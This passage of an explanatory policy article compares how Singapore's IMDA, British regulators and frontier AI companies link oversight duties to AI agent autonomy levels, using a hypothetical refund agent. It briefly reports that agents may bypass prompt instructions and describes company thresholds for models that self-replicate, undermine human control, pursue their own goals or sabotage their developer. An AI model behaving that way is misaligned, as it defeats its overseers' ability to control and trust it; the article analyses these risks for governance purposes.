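The refund agent mostly produces payments and messages, so the second item, taken literally, would require an employee to approve every refund and reply. But IMDA offers the list as examples, and it considers continuous oversight of all agents' work impractical at scale. The shop would have to decide for itself whether a $38 refund needs approval. The framework gives it good questions to ask, but no boundary that an inspector could enforce.

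IMDA advises organisations to enforce human approval through system controls, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. It also advises them to audit their human reviewers, for example by monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond.

Two of the framework's case studies are companies that do use levels. Dayos, which makes automation software, built an agent to handle its own IT requests. It scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores determined how much the agent may do:

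| Tier | Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets | Resolve the request with the user, with no engineer involved |
| 2 | 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | Diagnose the problem, then act if an engineer approves |
| 3 | 10% | Changes to security settings | Nothing |

Dayos sets an agent's autonomy level according to the risk of its task, rather than using the autonomy level to decide which precautions apply. The most autonomous tier has the lightest supervision, a review of some of the agent's decisions every two weeks, because all of the agent's actions in that tier are reversible.

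The drug company MSD comes closer to making duties increase with autonomy. It sorts its agents into five levels of "agency". Agents at the lower levels go through a light approval process, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at higher levels go through a review of the company's technical architecture, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels until that software is in place. But MSD's levels depend on permissions and access to data as well as human oversight, so an agent could move up because it gained access to more records, even if a person still approved everything it did.

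### Britain's regulators

Four British regulators, responsible for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). They hold that existing law applies to AI agents at every degree of autonomy. DRCF's March discussion paper, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), states that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". The joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law and regulation apply to personal AI agents.

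The competition regulator, the CMA, states most clearly that a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions just as it is for its staff's, even if another company supplied the agent (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*). Breaking consumer law can cost a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. In November, the financial regulator similarly reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)).

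If the refund agent wrongly denied customers money they were owed, the shop would be equally responsible under all four approval settings. The shop would gain no legal advantage by declaring a low autonomy level, because no duty depends on the declaration. It would also have a reason to choose its own safeguards, since it would pay for the agent's mistakes whether or not an employee approved them. But this responsibility takes effect mostly after the harm, and it doesn't require the shop to test anything before it stops checking refunds.

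Some firms have asked UK regulators for outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The law firm Wiggin reports that businesses want regulators to consider both what a system does and how autonomous it is, instead of dividing tools into "agentic" and "non-agentic". The DRCF's March paper discusses levels of AI agent and recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must seek human approval, but it doesn't set those thresholds and isn't a statement of policy.

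Interface goes further and argues that when an agent's autonomy significantly limits its user's control, responsibility should shift to developers, who are better placed to prevent harm. It models this on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability away from the person in the driving seat only after a public authority has judged the particular vehicle safe enough. Interface's proposal would need a similar authority for agents. Without one, a developer and a shop using its agent would argue after every bad refund about how much control the shop had.

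British data protection law already contains a trigger based on human involvement. Under a 2025 amendment, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision uses personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell that person about it, let them contest it, and let them obtain human intervention. Refusing a $38 refund for a kettle would probably not be significant enough, but closing a customer's account for suspected fraud might be.

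This trigger covers refused refunds, which the shop's approval settings miss. All four settings concern payments, so the agent can refuse a refund without any employee seeing the case, even when every payment requires approval. The DRCF lists the denial of a refund among the agent decisions that users may find hard to contest.

### What AI companies' thresholds measure

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test and protect their most advanced models. Some frameworks have used numbered levels with "autonomy" in the name. The companies revise them often, so the date of each version matters.

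Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a threshold called "Autonomy level 1" for models that could acquire resources by themselves and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The company removed this threshold in February 2025. The September 2025 version instead had thresholds for models that could automate the work of AI research teams and for models that could reason about their own situation well enough to undermine human control.

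The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, included "model autonomy" as one of four risk categories. In April 2025 the company replaced that category with "AI self-improvement" and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of subjects for further research. Autonomy remained part of other thresholds. For example, a model would reach the highest level for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention".

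Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 had a threshold called "AI R&D-4", for a model that could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. Reaching it required stronger security and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. All three companies attached safeguards to numbered or named levels of capability, which a product's approval setting doesn't change.

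These frameworks count limits on what a model is *allowed* to do alone as safeguards. Such limits include sealed test environments, restricted network access and monitoring. The usual autonomy scheme adds safeguards when an agent gets more freedom, whereas a company following one of these frameworks may give a model less freedom because it has become more capable.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision combines capability and use in one of its concerns, sabotage by the company's own models. The concern applies to models that can act with moderate autonomy, that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive systems. The last two conditions depend on how the company uses a model, so reducing a model's access could take it outside the concern without changing what it can do.

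The companies chose these thresholds themselves, but SB 53 gives some of them legal force. A large developer's published framework must describe the thresholds it uses to identify models capable of posing a catastrophic risk, which may have several tiers. A developer that doesn't follow its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework required an outside audit at a numbered autonomy level as part of managing catastrophic risk, California could in principle penalise the company for skipping the audit. The company could also rewrite the framework if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.
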